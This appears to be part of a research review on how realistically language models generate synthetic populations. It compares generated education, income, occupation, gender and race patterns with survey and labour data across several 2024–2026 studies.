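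Even a small score can mean a large gap. Suppose half of real people have some attribute. With base-2 logarithms, the score is roughly 0.008 if about 60 percent of generated people have it, 0.049 if 75 percent do, and 0.224 only if about 96 percent do. An average over many distributions also doesn't show whether the error is in schooling, income or something else.

### Links between attributes

*Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* introduced SSDataBench, the broadest test of such links, in May 2026. The benchmark applies a basic principle of survey research, that a representative sample should match the population's averages, spreads and associations. The sample doesn't have to predict what any one person is like.

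The benchmark covers demographics, socioeconomic status, marriage, health, abilities and attitudes. It tests five kinds of pattern. The examples in the table show what each kind would mean for schooling, jobs and pay.

| Kind of pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Distribution of one variable | The share of people with a degree |
| Association between two variables | How closely occupation follows education |
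| Prediction of an outcome from several variables | Income predicted from schooling, age and sex |
| Distribution of sequences of life events | The order in which people finish school, start work and marry |
| Association between a sequence and other attributes | Whether people from poorer families start work earlier |

The last two kinds need data that follow people through life. Four of the seven sources provide such data: the British and Chinese panels, and two American panels, the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth and Add Health. The other three are the US census, the General Social Survey and the annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, which collects detailed information on income.

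In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026), 15 models compressed real variety into a small set of simplified types when the prompt supplied little information about each person, a condition the study calls sparse conditioning. Single variables had too little spread, while associations between pairs of variables were often stronger than in human data, and outcomes were often easier to predict from other variables. Researchers call this pattern typological reasoning.

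The two findings are consistent, because too little variation in pay among people with the same schooling is enough to strengthen the correlation between schooling and pay. An economist who analysed such data could estimate the average return to a year of school correctly and still greatly underestimate how much luck, talent or a well-paid trade affects income.

The distortion grows when three attributes form a chain. Suppose 60 percent of graduates are professionals and 60 percent of graduate professionals are well paid. Then 36 in every 100 graduates are well-paid professionals. If a model raises both shares to 90 percent, that number rises to 81, and the number of other graduates falls from 64 to 19. Each exaggeration might look moderate on its own, but together they remove most of the graduates who aren't well-paid professionals. Checking education against occupation, and then occupation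 against income, could miss the size of the combined error.

SSDataBench is good evidence of a general tendency but weaker evidence about any particular pair of variables, because socioeconomic status is only one of its six subjects and its overall finding is qualified with "often". In the generated hip-fracture patients, some links were much too strong and others had almost vanished, sometimes in the output of the same model. How much a model exaggerates the link between education and occupation therefore has to be measured separately. The benchmark also covers models working from little information, and *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* reports preliminary gains from training on social science data.

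*Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) reports a coarser test, which compares survey respondents that models generated for Colorado and Mississippi. In the real data, Coloradans have more education, higher incomes and better health, and the generated data generally showed the same differences. The models were less accurate for Mississippi. In both states, they generated too few people with private health insurance, too few with no insurance and, especially in Mississippi, too many on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes.

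A model can pass this kind of test without getting the link between education and income right among individuals. If it gave more Coloradans degrees and, separately, gave more Coloradans high incomes, the state averages would differ in the right direction, but graduates within each state might earn no more than non-graduates.

### What a flow diagram can show

Some checks of generated people use no reference data. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 90,000 profiles for a model that plays the customer in conversations with AI agents. The profiles began with a Reddit dataset that lists each user's demographics and preferences. A language model turned the preferences into prose and wrote the other attributes, such as background and personality, and people verified the results. A flow diagram traces the profiles from education through occupation to income.

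In a diagram like this, each column stands for an attribute, and the width of a band shows how many people have both of the values it connects, such as a bachelor's degree and an office job. This makes gross errors easy to spot, such as a thick band from "no schooling" to "doctor" or an income group with nobody in it.

It is much less useful for judging whether the links have the right strength, as the invented population of 1,000 workers from the previous section shows.

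| Band (invented figures) | Reference | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates to professional jobs | 240 | 351 |
| Graduates to office jobs | 100 | 40 |
| Graduates to manual jobs | 60 | 9 |
| Others to professional jobs | 120 | 19 |
| Others to office jobs | 180 | 103 |
| Others to manual jobs | 300 | 478 |

Both diagrams would have their broadest bands in the same places, from graduates to professional jobs and from everyone else to manual jobs. The generated diagram might even look more convincing, since fewer bands would cross. The people it lacks, such as graduates in manual jobs, form only thin bands in the reference diagram, so a reader who saw only the generated diagram probably wouldn't notice they were missing.

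The usual three-column design also has the same weakness as two joined tables. The occupation column groups all waiters together, whatever their education, so the diagram can't show whether waiters with degrees earn more. Colouring each band by education across the whole diagram would solve this, and so would a table with all three attributes.

To support a claim of realism, the researchers would need a second diagram with the same categories, made from data on real people. For the UserLM-R1 profiles, it isn't obvious who those people should be. Reddit users aren't a cross-section of any country, and the customers of a particular business may resemble neither Reddit users nor the general population. The experiments that Zhang and colleagues report score how well the simulated customer stays in character, pursues its goals and resists manipulation. They don't compare the profiles with a census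 or labour statistics. The model can be a good practice partner for a sales agent even if its profiles have the wrong mix of jobs.

### Less spread, but a similar gradient

Powdthavee's study examines how income relates to life satisfaction, using data on 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories in the World Values Survey. Six models received each person's demographic, economic and attitudinal details and predicted their life satisfaction. The schooling and incomes were therefore real, and the models generated only the life satisfaction ratings.

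In the table, an income step is one point on the ten-point scale people use to place their household's income within their country. The last column is the first column divided by the second.

| | Rise in satisfaction per income step | Average spread within income groups | Rise relative to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 0.217 | 2.168 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.256 | 0.864 | 0.30 |
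| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.262 | 0.898 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.240 | 1.642 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.249 | 0.977 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.239 | 1.021 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.284 | 0.945 | 0.30 |

All six models predicted that richer people are more satisfied, and they exaggerated the effect by only 10 to 31 percent. But within income groups, predicted satisfaction varied 24 to 60 percent less than in the survey. Relative to that variation, the effect of income was two to three times as large as in the survey for most of the models, so the predictions make income look like a far better guide to satisfaction than it is.

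Some of this compression would occur even if the models made the best possible guess from each profile. People with identical profiles still differ, and the best guess for each of them is the average for that profile. If a profile explains a fifth of the variance in satisfaction, the best guesses will have only about 45 percent of the real spread. So the compressed spread doesn't by itself show that the models misrepresent poor or rich people. The steeper gradients are a separate error, because the best guesses would reproduce each income group's average exactly.

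Powdthavee mainly examined which groups vary most in life satisfaction. In the survey, poorer people differ more from one another than richer people do. The models largely reproduced this pattern after the study adjusted for their smaller overall spread. The decline in spread with income was statistically indistinguishable from the survey's for Claude and DeepSeek, and steeper for the other four models. No model matched the full profile exactly. At the top of the income scale, Claude's spread was 22 percent above its own average, while the survey's was about average. The models also reproduced the direction of the differences in spread by education and employment.

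Two further experiments tested where the models get this pattern. In the first, Claude received the profiles of 2,000 people with the income changed to each of the ten positions in turn and nothing else changed. Higher income strongly raised the predicted satisfaction but hardly changed its spread. In the second, the profiles left out income, and predicted satisfaction still varied more among poorer people than among richer ones, by almost as much as before. Gemini and DeepSeek gave a similar but somewhat weaker result.

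The pattern must therefore come largely from other details in the profile, which may include schooling, employment and material hardship. So leaving income out of a prompt doesn't remove income differences from the result, because the remaining attributes can carry much of the same information.

### Differences between education groups

Researchers can also use attitude surveys to test whether models exaggerate how much schooling predicts about a person. The results depend on the survey and what the researchers measure.

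D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, gave four models the profiles of real participants in a 2024 Eurobarometer survey, the European Union's regular opinion poll. The models then answered the survey's questions about artificial intelligence. On general attitudes, several models largely preserved the order of the education groups, so groups that were more favourable towards AI in the survey tended to be more favourable in the generated answers. The models did less well on questions about specific uses of AI at work. Even when a model kept the order, its answers as a whole could be too high or too low.

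The researchers also trained four conventional statistical models on the real answers. These models predicted individuals best and matched the survey averages closely, but their predictions varied much less than the real answers. This compression therefore occurs in conventional models as well as language models, and it becomes a problem when someone uses the predictions as a population.

In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center that generated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. This is much like the types in SSDataBench, with too little variety within groups and too much difference between them.

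*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys on seven topics, including health, employment, crime and education. The models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and flattened them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On specific questions, they sharpened differences by education, sex and race but erased differences in people's experience, such as their access to services. A model can therefore overstate the differences between graduates and non-graduates in one part of a questionnaire and understate them in another.

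The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average, even though that average, like a shuffled census sample, contains no link at all. The models did better in the well-being study, where the gradients had the right sign and roughly the right size, possibly because the profiles there included attitudes as well as demographic details.

Accuracy was lowest for disadvantaged groups: people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities.

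## Does generated pay follow occupation as real pay does?

Language models usually give higher salaries to people in better-paid occupations, but they get many of the pay gaps between occupations wrong. Within an occupation, they give men and women almost the same pay, although their real pay differs. There is much less evidence on the link between education and income.

### Pay between occupations

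The largest test of generated salaries is the audit by van der Linden and colleagues. They used a fixed prompt to request profiles of people in named occupations in the United States. Each profile had seven fields: name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. The researchers sent each request separately, so that one profile could not affect the next, and collected up to 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model. Because the prompt supplied the occupation, the audit measures the pay a model gives each job, but not the mix of jobs it would generate on its own.

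Across 41 occupations, the rank correlation between generated salaries and official median earnings was between 0.73 and 0.80, depending on the model. A typical occupation was therefore seven to nine places away from its real rank.

All four models overestimated pay in prestigious occupations, most of all for chief executives. GPT-4's median for chief executives was 132 percent above the official figure, and Gemini's was 1,425 percent above it (about fifteen times as high). Part of the error may arise because the official category includes the heads of small organisations, while the press mostly reports the pay of people who run very large ones. Even an error this large hardly affects the rank correlation.

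An earlier study, *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024), found a closer match between recommended and real pay. It had GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 recommend salaries for job candidates as a hiring manager would. Across 18 occupations, the median recommendations had an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 with US median earnings. Extreme values strongly affect this measure, and the 18 occupations included physicians and surgeons, who earn far more than the rest.

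The table shows six of the occupations. The model columns give the average offer to candidates with names typical of white men when the prompt also included a biography.

| Occupation | US median earnings | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal trainer | $40,982 | $59,278 | $65,612 |
| Secondary school teacher | $63,636 | $63,266 | $70,269 |
| Professor | $81,492 | $116,128 | $130,250 |
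| Lawyer | $153,540 | $131,434 | $158,606 |
| Dentist | $186,740 | $127,866 | $136,500 |
| Surgeon | $343,990 | $366,656 | $404,350 |

For these candidates, the correlation between GPT-3.5's offers and real earnings is 0.96 across all 18 occupations, but 0.88 without physicians and surgeons. Among the remaining 16, GPT-3.5's offers rise by only about $540 for each extra $1,000 of real pay. Real dentists earn about 4.6 times as much as personal trainers, but both models offered dentists only about twice as much. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because many dentists own their practices and a hiring manager would be setting an employee's salary.

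Models can exaggerate the pay of one prestigious occupation and understate the pay of another. They can also give the same work a different salary when its job title changes. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models the details of real US jobs and asked for the annual salary. They paired AI-related jobs with similar jobs unrelated to AI, then swapped the titles and left the occupation, location and industry unchanged. The AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2 percent on average, while the AI jobs paid only 2.7 percent more in the official records.

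That comparison probably overstates the error. The records give the prevailing wage, an official standard for an occupation, area and skill level, and the study matched the jobs on occupation, state and level. Employers may well pay AI specialists more than the standard. But the job title affected the models' estimates, so a persona called a "machine learning engineer" could get a higher salary than a "software developer" with the same duties.

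### Pay within an occupation

Van der Linden and colleagues also compared men's and women's pay within the same occupation. In the official data, the median gap across occupations was $7,592 a year in men's favour. It was $0 in the personas from GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, and $750 in Gemini's. Among real software developers, men earn about $14,000 more than women, but three of the four models gave male and female developers identical salaries. This comparison covers at most 24 occupations per model.

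A median gap of zero can hide small differences, because models tend to give round numbers. Nghiem and colleagues found that the median offers to men and women were almost identical, so they compared averages. Across 16 occupations, the average gap was between 0.1 and 1 percent, depending on the model and whether the prompt included a biography. The gap in real earnings was 13 percent. When the prompt included a biography, most of the statistically significant gaps favoured men's names. In the later audit, rounding could hide gaps as small as these, but it could not hide a gap of $14,000.

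Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that the models largely treat salary as a property of the occupation. In terms of probabilities:

P(income | occupation, gender, ethnicity) ≈ P(income | occupation)

Once the model has the occupation, the person's other attributes hardly change the salary it generates. If a model gave everyone the real median for their job, it would rank occupations correctly by pay, but the large overlap in pay between jobs such as electrician and elementary school teacher would disappear. A company that used these personas to estimate how many electricians could afford a $50,000 van would conclude that either all of them could or none could. Powdthavee warns against relying on generated well-being data, especially when absolute levels or the extremes matter.

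The audit supports this conclusion more strongly for gender than for pay differences in general. Its published pay comparisons use medians, and two sets of salaries can have the same median but very different spreads. Generated electricians' salaries might still range from $45,000 to $90,000, for example, as long as the range was the same for men and women.

Equal pay within each job also doesn't guarantee equal pay overall, because a model can give people different jobs. Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT and LLaMA to suggest jobs and their average pay for a friend who had lost a job in the United States and might have to return to a particular country. ChatGPT gave men and women almost equal pay for the same job. But when the country was Mexico, the median salary of the jobs it suggested was $30,000 for men and $29,000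 for women, compared with $85,000 to $106,000 for every other country.

The difference came largely from the choice of jobs, so a check of pay within each job would have missed most of it. In two of the three versions of the prompt, ChatGPT suggested software and engineering jobs in more than 90 percent of its answers for every country except Mexico. For Mexico, it suggested them in less than 15 percent of its answers in all three versions. When the prompt named no country, median pay was also low, at $33,000 for men and $45,000 for women. Mentioning another country therefore seems to have led ChatGPT to suggest jobs requiring more skill, except when that country was Mexico.

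### Fairness training or too little variety?

Post-training meant to prevent discrimination may have taught the models to give men and women the same salary. Alternatively, the models may vary salaries too little in general. If fairness training is the cause, pay should still vary with attributes that employers can legitimately consider, such as experience. If the cause is too little variety, all pay differences between people in the same job should shrink.

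Some of the best evidence comes from *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, in which four versions of ChatGPT recommended an opening salary offer for a recent graduate whom Google was hiring as a programme manager. Across 395,200 requests, the researchers varied the candidate's pronouns, university and undergraduate major but kept the job title and location the same. Changing the pronouns altered the average offer by about $1,060, or 1 percent, while changing the university from the University of Phoenix's online programme to Harvard raised it by about $11,600.

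These models varied pay within a job when the prompt included relevant details, and university affected pay far more than gender did. This pattern is more consistent with fairness training than with a general lack of variety. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from hiring, where models still favoured prestigious education after post-training had reduced their demographic biases.

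Nghiem and colleagues also suggest that post-training may explain some of their results. When the prompt included a biography, both models offered higher pay to Black men's names than to white men's names in 16 of 28 occupations, and lower pay in only one or two. Too little variety could shrink a pay gap but would not normally reverse it. Without biographies, however, white men's names usually received the highest offers in the occupations where the groups differed significantly. If fairness training caused the reversal, its effect depended heavily on the prompt.

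Salinas and colleagues' comparison of a base model, LLaMA, with a post-trained one, ChatGPT, is harder to interpret. LLaMA gave men and women different pay, though the gaps were smaller than in US labour statistics, while ChatGPT gave them almost the same pay. Fairness training would produce this difference between the models, but LLaMA's answers also varied much more in general. It suggested 6,106 different job titles, compared with ChatGPT's 614, and some of its salaries exceeded $1 million. Some of its gender differences may therefore have been noise.

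Gemini's results in the 2026 audit are weak evidence against the idea that efforts to make models' output more diverse also removed the pay gap. Its personas varied more in gender and race than those of the other models, which van der Linden and colleagues link to such efforts by Google. If those efforts had also removed the pay gap, Gemini should have had one of the smallest gaps, but it was the only model with a median gap above zero. The evidence is weak because a developer can train a model to generate more diverse people without changing their salaries.

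Whether a small pay gap between men and women is desirable also depends on the type of request. It usually is in salary recommendations, because a hiring manager should offer equally qualified men and women the same salary. But a persona is supposed to describe a worker in an economy where pay is unequal. A model trained to give fair recommendations might also generate personas with too small a gap, which would make the data less accurate.

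Both explanations are probably partly right. Fairness training helps explain why pronouns affect salary advice so much less than universities do. In the persona audit, however, the prompt specified only the person's occupation and country, so there was little to make one electrician's salary different from another's.

The audit's published profiles include each person's age, which could help separate the two explanations. Real pay rises with experience, especially early in a career. If older generated electricians also earned more than younger ones, but men and women earned the same, fairness training would be the better explanation. If pay varied with neither age nor gender, too little variety would be the better explanation.

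### Pay and education

The real reward for education depends on whom researchers compare. Among full-time US workers, median pay is 61 percent higher for people with a bachelor's degree than for those with only a high school diploma. *The Human Capital Accumulation at Research Infrastructures* (2025) gives a median premium of 52 percent for a four-year degree across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It also reports that estimates of the premium for one extra year of education range from 6 to 18 percent, with a median of 10 to 12 percent.

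The pay gap between education groups can vary greatly with how the groups are defined, so anyone who tests a model against real figures has to use the same definitions. In the US survey data in *Where Do the Returns to Schooling Come From?* (2025), average log earnings are 10.18 for high school graduates and 10.73 for people who completed a bachelor's degree, a difference of about 73 percent. But the high school group includes people who went on to complete a degree. Without them, its average falls to about 9.9, and the typical person with a degree earns more than twice as much as the typical high school graduate without one.

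Apparently, no published study has fitted a wage equation to personas written freely by a language model, or measured how much more the graduates among them earn. The negotiation experiment cannot fill this gap because all its candidates had a bachelor's degree, but it shows how the university and major affect the recommended salary. The table gives the change in that salary compared with a prompt that left out the university or major.

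| Detail in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Average of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | +$7,557 | +$3,940 | +$5,991 |
| "Xyzzy" (an invented major) | −$4,432 | −$1,010 | −$2,030 |
| Nursing | −$11,932 | −$3,228 | −$5,980 |
| Literature | −$20,502 | −$10,218 | −$12,186 |
| Harvard | +$7,636 | +$5,198 | +$7,100 |
| Hogwarts (from the Harry Potter novels) | −$6 | +$2,191 | +$1,397 |
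| University of Phoenix, online | −$3,106 | −$5,135 | −$4,465 |

On average, the invented major led to higher offers than 14 of the 17 real ones, and Hogwarts led to higher offers than 35 of the 41 real universities. No labour statistics could justify either result. The models seem to base offers partly on a name's reputation, or its lack of bad associations, rather than on what graduates earn.

The results for majors are also hard to compare with real pay, because the prompt said that the project required expertise in the candidate's major. A literature graduate was joining a literature project, which might in reality pay less than a computing project. The results for universities are easier to interpret, because changing the university left the work the same. But whether the candidate or the employer asked for advice affected the recommended salary more than any university did. GPT-4o recommended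 about $22,400 more when the candidate asked, so a salary from a negotiation prompt is a poor guide to the salary the same model would write in a persona.

An experiment that fixes the job also leaves out the part of education's effect that comes from access to better-paid occupations. To measure the whole effect, a researcher could have a model generate people with an education, occupation and income, then fit the wage equation first without occupation and then with it. The schooling coefficient in the first equation would show the total effect of education on pay, and in the second it would show the effect among people with the same job. If generated salary depended only on occupation, the second coefficient would be about zero, even if the first matched the real figure.

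*Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* may already have suitable data for calculating the income premium for education. It used models to generate survey respondents for Colorado and Mississippi, with both an education level and an income. The education levels were closer to the real distribution (average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.018) than the incomes were (0.045), so errors in the incomes alone could make the calculated premium wrong.

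The diffusion model that Bhatt and colleagues trained on census records gives an example of a good result. It reproduced the order of earnings by education and the way pay rises with age and then levels off, even for a group as narrow as women born in China who work in the US private sector.

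## Whom do models place in each occupation?

When a prompt names an occupation, most models generate much the same worker each time, almost always of the same gender. In English, that worker is a woman more often than in labour statistics, even in some jobs that men mostly do. But when occupations are ranked by their share of women, the order stays close to the familiar one.

### The typical worker

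The clearest evidence is the audit by van der Linden and colleagues, which covers GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. For each of 41 occupations, they calculated the share of personas that had the most common gender and the most common race. The table shows the median across occupations.

| Model | Personas with the most common gender | Personas with the most common race |
|---|---|---|
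| DeepSeek | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini | 89% | 62% |

In a typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every persona the same gender. With two genders, entropy is at most 1, for an even split. Average entropy across occupations was 0.15 for Mistral, 0.30 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for Gemini, compared with 0.66 in the real workforce. An entropy of 0.66 corresponds to a split of about 83 to 17, and 0.15 to about 98 to 2.

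This is partly because each request was separate, so a model had no record of the thousands of male electricians it had already generated. The name also came before gender and ethnicity in the list of fields, so it probably determined both. To make a fifth of its software developers women, a model would have to start a fifth of its replies with a woman's name, but most of the models gave one gender nearly all the probability.

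Race varied more than gender, but in three of the models it still varied much less than in reality. Entropy, which measures this variety, has a maximum of 2 for four groups. It averaged between 0.62 and 0.83 for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, compared with 1.31 in reality. Gemini came close at 1.26, but 99.9 percent of its housekeepers and 96 percent of its cooks were Hispanic. A model can come close to the real entropy and still get each group's share wrong. In an occupation with a typical share of White workers, Gemini's White share was 44 percentage points too low.

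### Too many women or too few?

On average, the audit's personas include slightly too many women. This seems to conflict with the regression that combines the four models, which puts women 6.1 points below their real share in the median occupation.

Both results can be true if the errors differ between occupations. Suppose women hold 15, 36 and 90 percent of the jobs in three occupations, and women make up 78, 30 and 100 percent of the people a model generates in them. The model's share of women is six percentage points too low in the second occupation but about 22 points too high on average across the three.

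The results also depend on the type of regression. The paper's main method gives less weight to outlying occupations, and the paper also reports an ordinary regression that weights all occupations equally. The table converts both sets of results into the share of women each model would generate in the median occupation, where the real share is 36 percent.

| Model | Ordinary regression | Less weight on outliers |
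|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47% | 47% |
| Mistral | 46% | 43% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 44% |
| Gemini | 37% | 28% |

Only Gemini falls below the real share of women, and only when outliers are given less weight. Those outliers probably include engineers and software developers. Women hold 15 and 20 percent of these jobs, respectively, but made up 78 and 85 percent of Gemini's personas. Giving such occupations less weight lowers the whole curve. The combined figure of −6.1 points comes from the same method, which may be why it is negative even though three of the four models are well above the real share. The combined figure is therefore weak evidence that models leave women out of mixed occupations.

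### Professional, service and manual work

The errors partly follow occupational status. The personas over-represented women most in high-status professional jobs, such as engineer, software developer, author and biologist. They also over-represented women among nurses, childcare workers, primary school teachers, housekeepers and cooks, but by less, because women already hold most of these jobs. They over-represented men most among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians.

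The racial errors were larger.

| Group | Average error, all models | Extreme cases |
|---|---|---|
| White | −31 points | Biologists in Mistral (−84) |
| Black | −9 points | Nearly absent from many occupations |
| Hispanic | +17 points | Housekeepers in all four models (about +48) |
| Asian | +12 points | Biologists in Mistral (+87), librarians in DeepSeek (+82) |

Part of the White shortfall arises because official statistics count a worker who is both Hispanic and White in both groups, whereas fewer than 1 percent of the personas had more than one label. The four average errors add up to −11 points, so double counting probably explains about a third of the shortfall.

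It can't explain why the models generate so few Black workers. In an occupation where about 11 percent of real workers are Black, the combined regression predicts that about 0.3 percent of generated personas will be. Black personas appeared mainly in a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4.

A user who asks for a biologist, a housekeeper and an electrician is likely to get an Asian biologist, a Hispanic woman as the housekeeper and a male electrician. Each of these people is plausible, but across a whole set of personas, race and gender track occupational status much more closely than they do in reality. The models greatly exaggerate a real pattern among housekeepers, about half of whom are Hispanic. They also generate too many female engineers, which is a different kind of error because most real engineers are men.

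### Stories about 106 occupations

Models also favor women when they write fiction. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write the opening of a story whose main character had a given occupation. The models were Llama 3.2, three sizes of Gemma 2, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four versions of Gemini 1.5 and 2.0. Each wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, in separate conversations. The prompt asked for the character's full name, and the researchers used software to infer gender from it. In a hand check of 3,000 stories, the software was right 98.8 percent of the time.

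Women made up at least 80 percent of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. In the median occupation, men made up less than 20 percent of every model's characters, compared with 47 percent in reality. Lawyers and emergency medical workers were mostly women in the stories, although people tend to see these jobs as neutral or slightly male.

The order of the occupations changed much less. Chen and colleagues ranked them by the share of men in the stories and compared this ranking with one from US labour statistics for 2023 and one from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of occupations and 0 when they agree on half. The table shows four of the ten models.

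| Model | Agreement with the real workforce | Agreement with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.46 |

All ten models agreed more closely with the ratings than with the workforce. This is weak evidence that they reproduce what people believe about jobs rather than who does them. The gap is small for GPT-4o, and the labour statistics combine some jobs that the ratings keep apart, such as writer and author, which alone could lower the models' agreement with the workforce. There is stronger evidence that a model can generate far too many women and still rank occupations in a conventional order.

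### Does reversing the majority remove the stereotype?

Van der Linden and colleagues found that models reversed the real gender majority in 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model. In 20 of them, the model made women the majority in a job that men mostly do, and in the other seven it made men the majority in a job that women mostly do. Gemini accounted for ten of the 27. All four models made most chefs women, although women are only 23 percent of real chefs, and three of the four did the same for chemists (36 percent women) and doctors (46 percent).

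Reversing an occupation's gender imbalance usually makes a generated workforce less realistic than exaggerating it does. If a model made every engineer a man, its share of women would be 15 percentage points too low, whereas Gemini's share is 63 points too high. A company using these personas to plan sizes of protective clothing for engineers would do better with the all-male version.

Whether a reversal weakens the stereotype depends partly on how much the personas vary. The share of women among generated chefs ranged from 59 to 100 percent, depending on the model. Chefs who are 59 percent women are more mixed than real ones, and a reader who saw many of them would not learn to expect either gender. If all the chefs were women, the reader would learn to expect a woman instead of a man, and Chen and colleagues warn that such overcorrection can create new stereotypes.

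If a model raises the share of women in nearly every job, some mostly male jobs will become mostly female, but women will still be most common in the jobs people already associate with them. This is largely what happened in the stories. In the persona audit, women's share increased most in professional jobs, while men kept more than their real share of driving, construction and electrical work. Such a population challenges the idea that engineers are men but strengthens the idea that electricians are. Gemini came closest to preserving the real differences in women's share between occupations, but 85 percent of its software developers were women.

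Van der Linden and colleagues argue that a departure from labour statistics does not by itself show harm. They say that generating extra women in high-status jobs may be aspirational, but that making nearly all housekeepers Hispanic is a harmful stereotype. The distinction makes sense for fiction, where a writer may well want more female engineers than there are in the real workforce. It matters less for survey samples and product tests, where both errors misrepresent the population the user needs.

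### Age and experience

Even when men and women have the same job title, a model can make one group more senior. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) tested this in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*. In June 2024, they had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, half for women's names and half for men's. They matched the names for popularity, ethnicity and the age people associate with them.

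Applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with men's names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. When the model chose the name and gender itself, the men were still 1.3 years older than the women in the same occupation, so the choice of names does not explain the difference.

According to the US census, men and women in the workforce have had similar age distributions since 2009, but the researchers had no census data on age by gender within each occupation. Women may really be younger in professions they have entered in large numbers only recently, so some of the age gap could be accurate. However, a consistent gap in one direction across 54 varied occupations is hard to reconcile with the similar ages of men and women in the workforce overall.

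A gap of 0.9 years is small, but in the wage equation that Bhatt and colleagues fitted to census records, it would lower pay by about 5 percent for someone with ten years of experience and 3 percent for someone with twenty. The personas in the 2026 audit had almost no gender pay gap, but a user who calculated salaries from these résumés would create one.

GPT-4o mini also scored the résumés from 1 to 100. It gave older applicants higher scores, and each year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, or little more than one point over thirty years. Older men scored highest, which would favour men for senior posts, but young women scored above young men.

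### Newer models and other languages

The persona audit used one English prompt, and some of the model versions it tested are no longer available. Studies from 2026 test newer models but use different tasks.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found much the same pattern in OLMo 3 7B, a small open model. The researchers gave the model an occupation and said whether the person had a university degree, and the model wrote a story about that person. Compared with US labour statistics for 2025, the stories had too many women in all but the most male-dominated of 15 occupations, and the surplus grew with each stage of post-training. The researchers chose some of these occupations because early tests had shown a surplus of women, but women were also overrepresented in nearly all of the 84 jobs they had considered.

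The differences between occupations remained very large. The odds that the character was a woman were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than 1/150 as high for a carpenter. These figures alone don't show that the models exaggerate, because real secretaries are overwhelmingly women and real carpenters are overwhelmingly men.

A degree roughly doubled the odds that the character was a woman, whatever the occupation. In the 2020 US population figures that Zhou and colleagues used, the odds were only about 10% higher with a degree. The real link may be stronger among people with the same job, so a fair test would need data on gender and education within each occupation. Still, the result suggests that changing a persona's education can also change its gender, even when the job stays the same.

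The surplus of women does not appear in every language and format. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout, on 12 occupations and 10 household activities. They asked the models who usually does each one in the United States, India, Kenya or Nigeria, and had them write scripts and other media about a person doing it. Among the five general-purpose models, men's share was 44 percent as implied by the direct answers and 66 percent among the characters. For cooks, men's share rose from 16 to 79 percent.

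The shift towards men was strongest in Hindi and Yoruba, and also clear in Swahili. When the prompts described India, Kenya or Nigeria in English, the shift was small and not statistically significant. Language probably explains part of the contrast with the English-language audits, but the tasks also differed. Kazemi and colleagues asked for film, video and podcast material, and the share of men in the results moved towards the roughly 75 percent that earlier research had found in film and television. Image generators also overrepresent men. According to *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), women are 48 percent of real scientists but only 1 to 18 percent of the scientists in generated images.

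These studies all supplied the occupation or activity, but in *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) let the models choose it. They asked 12 models, including the GPT-5 family, for 10,000 "diverse" user profiles each, in batches of 20. Men were more often engineers, skilled manual workers and drivers, and women worked more often in healthcare, design, media and marketing. Women made up 86 percent of the nurses generated by GPT-5 and more than 90 percent of those generated by each of the other 11 models.

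Of every 100 men generated by GPT-4 and GPT-5 nano, 27 would have had to change occupational group for the men's distribution across groups to match the women's. For Mistral-medium, the least balanced model, the figure was 45.

Cao and colleagues also calculated Cramér's V and rescaled it so that a score above 1 means more than a conventionally large association.

| Association | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
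|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupation | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| Gender and education | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Ethnicity and occupation | 0.80 | 1.37 |
| Ethnicity and education | 0.55 | 0.91 |

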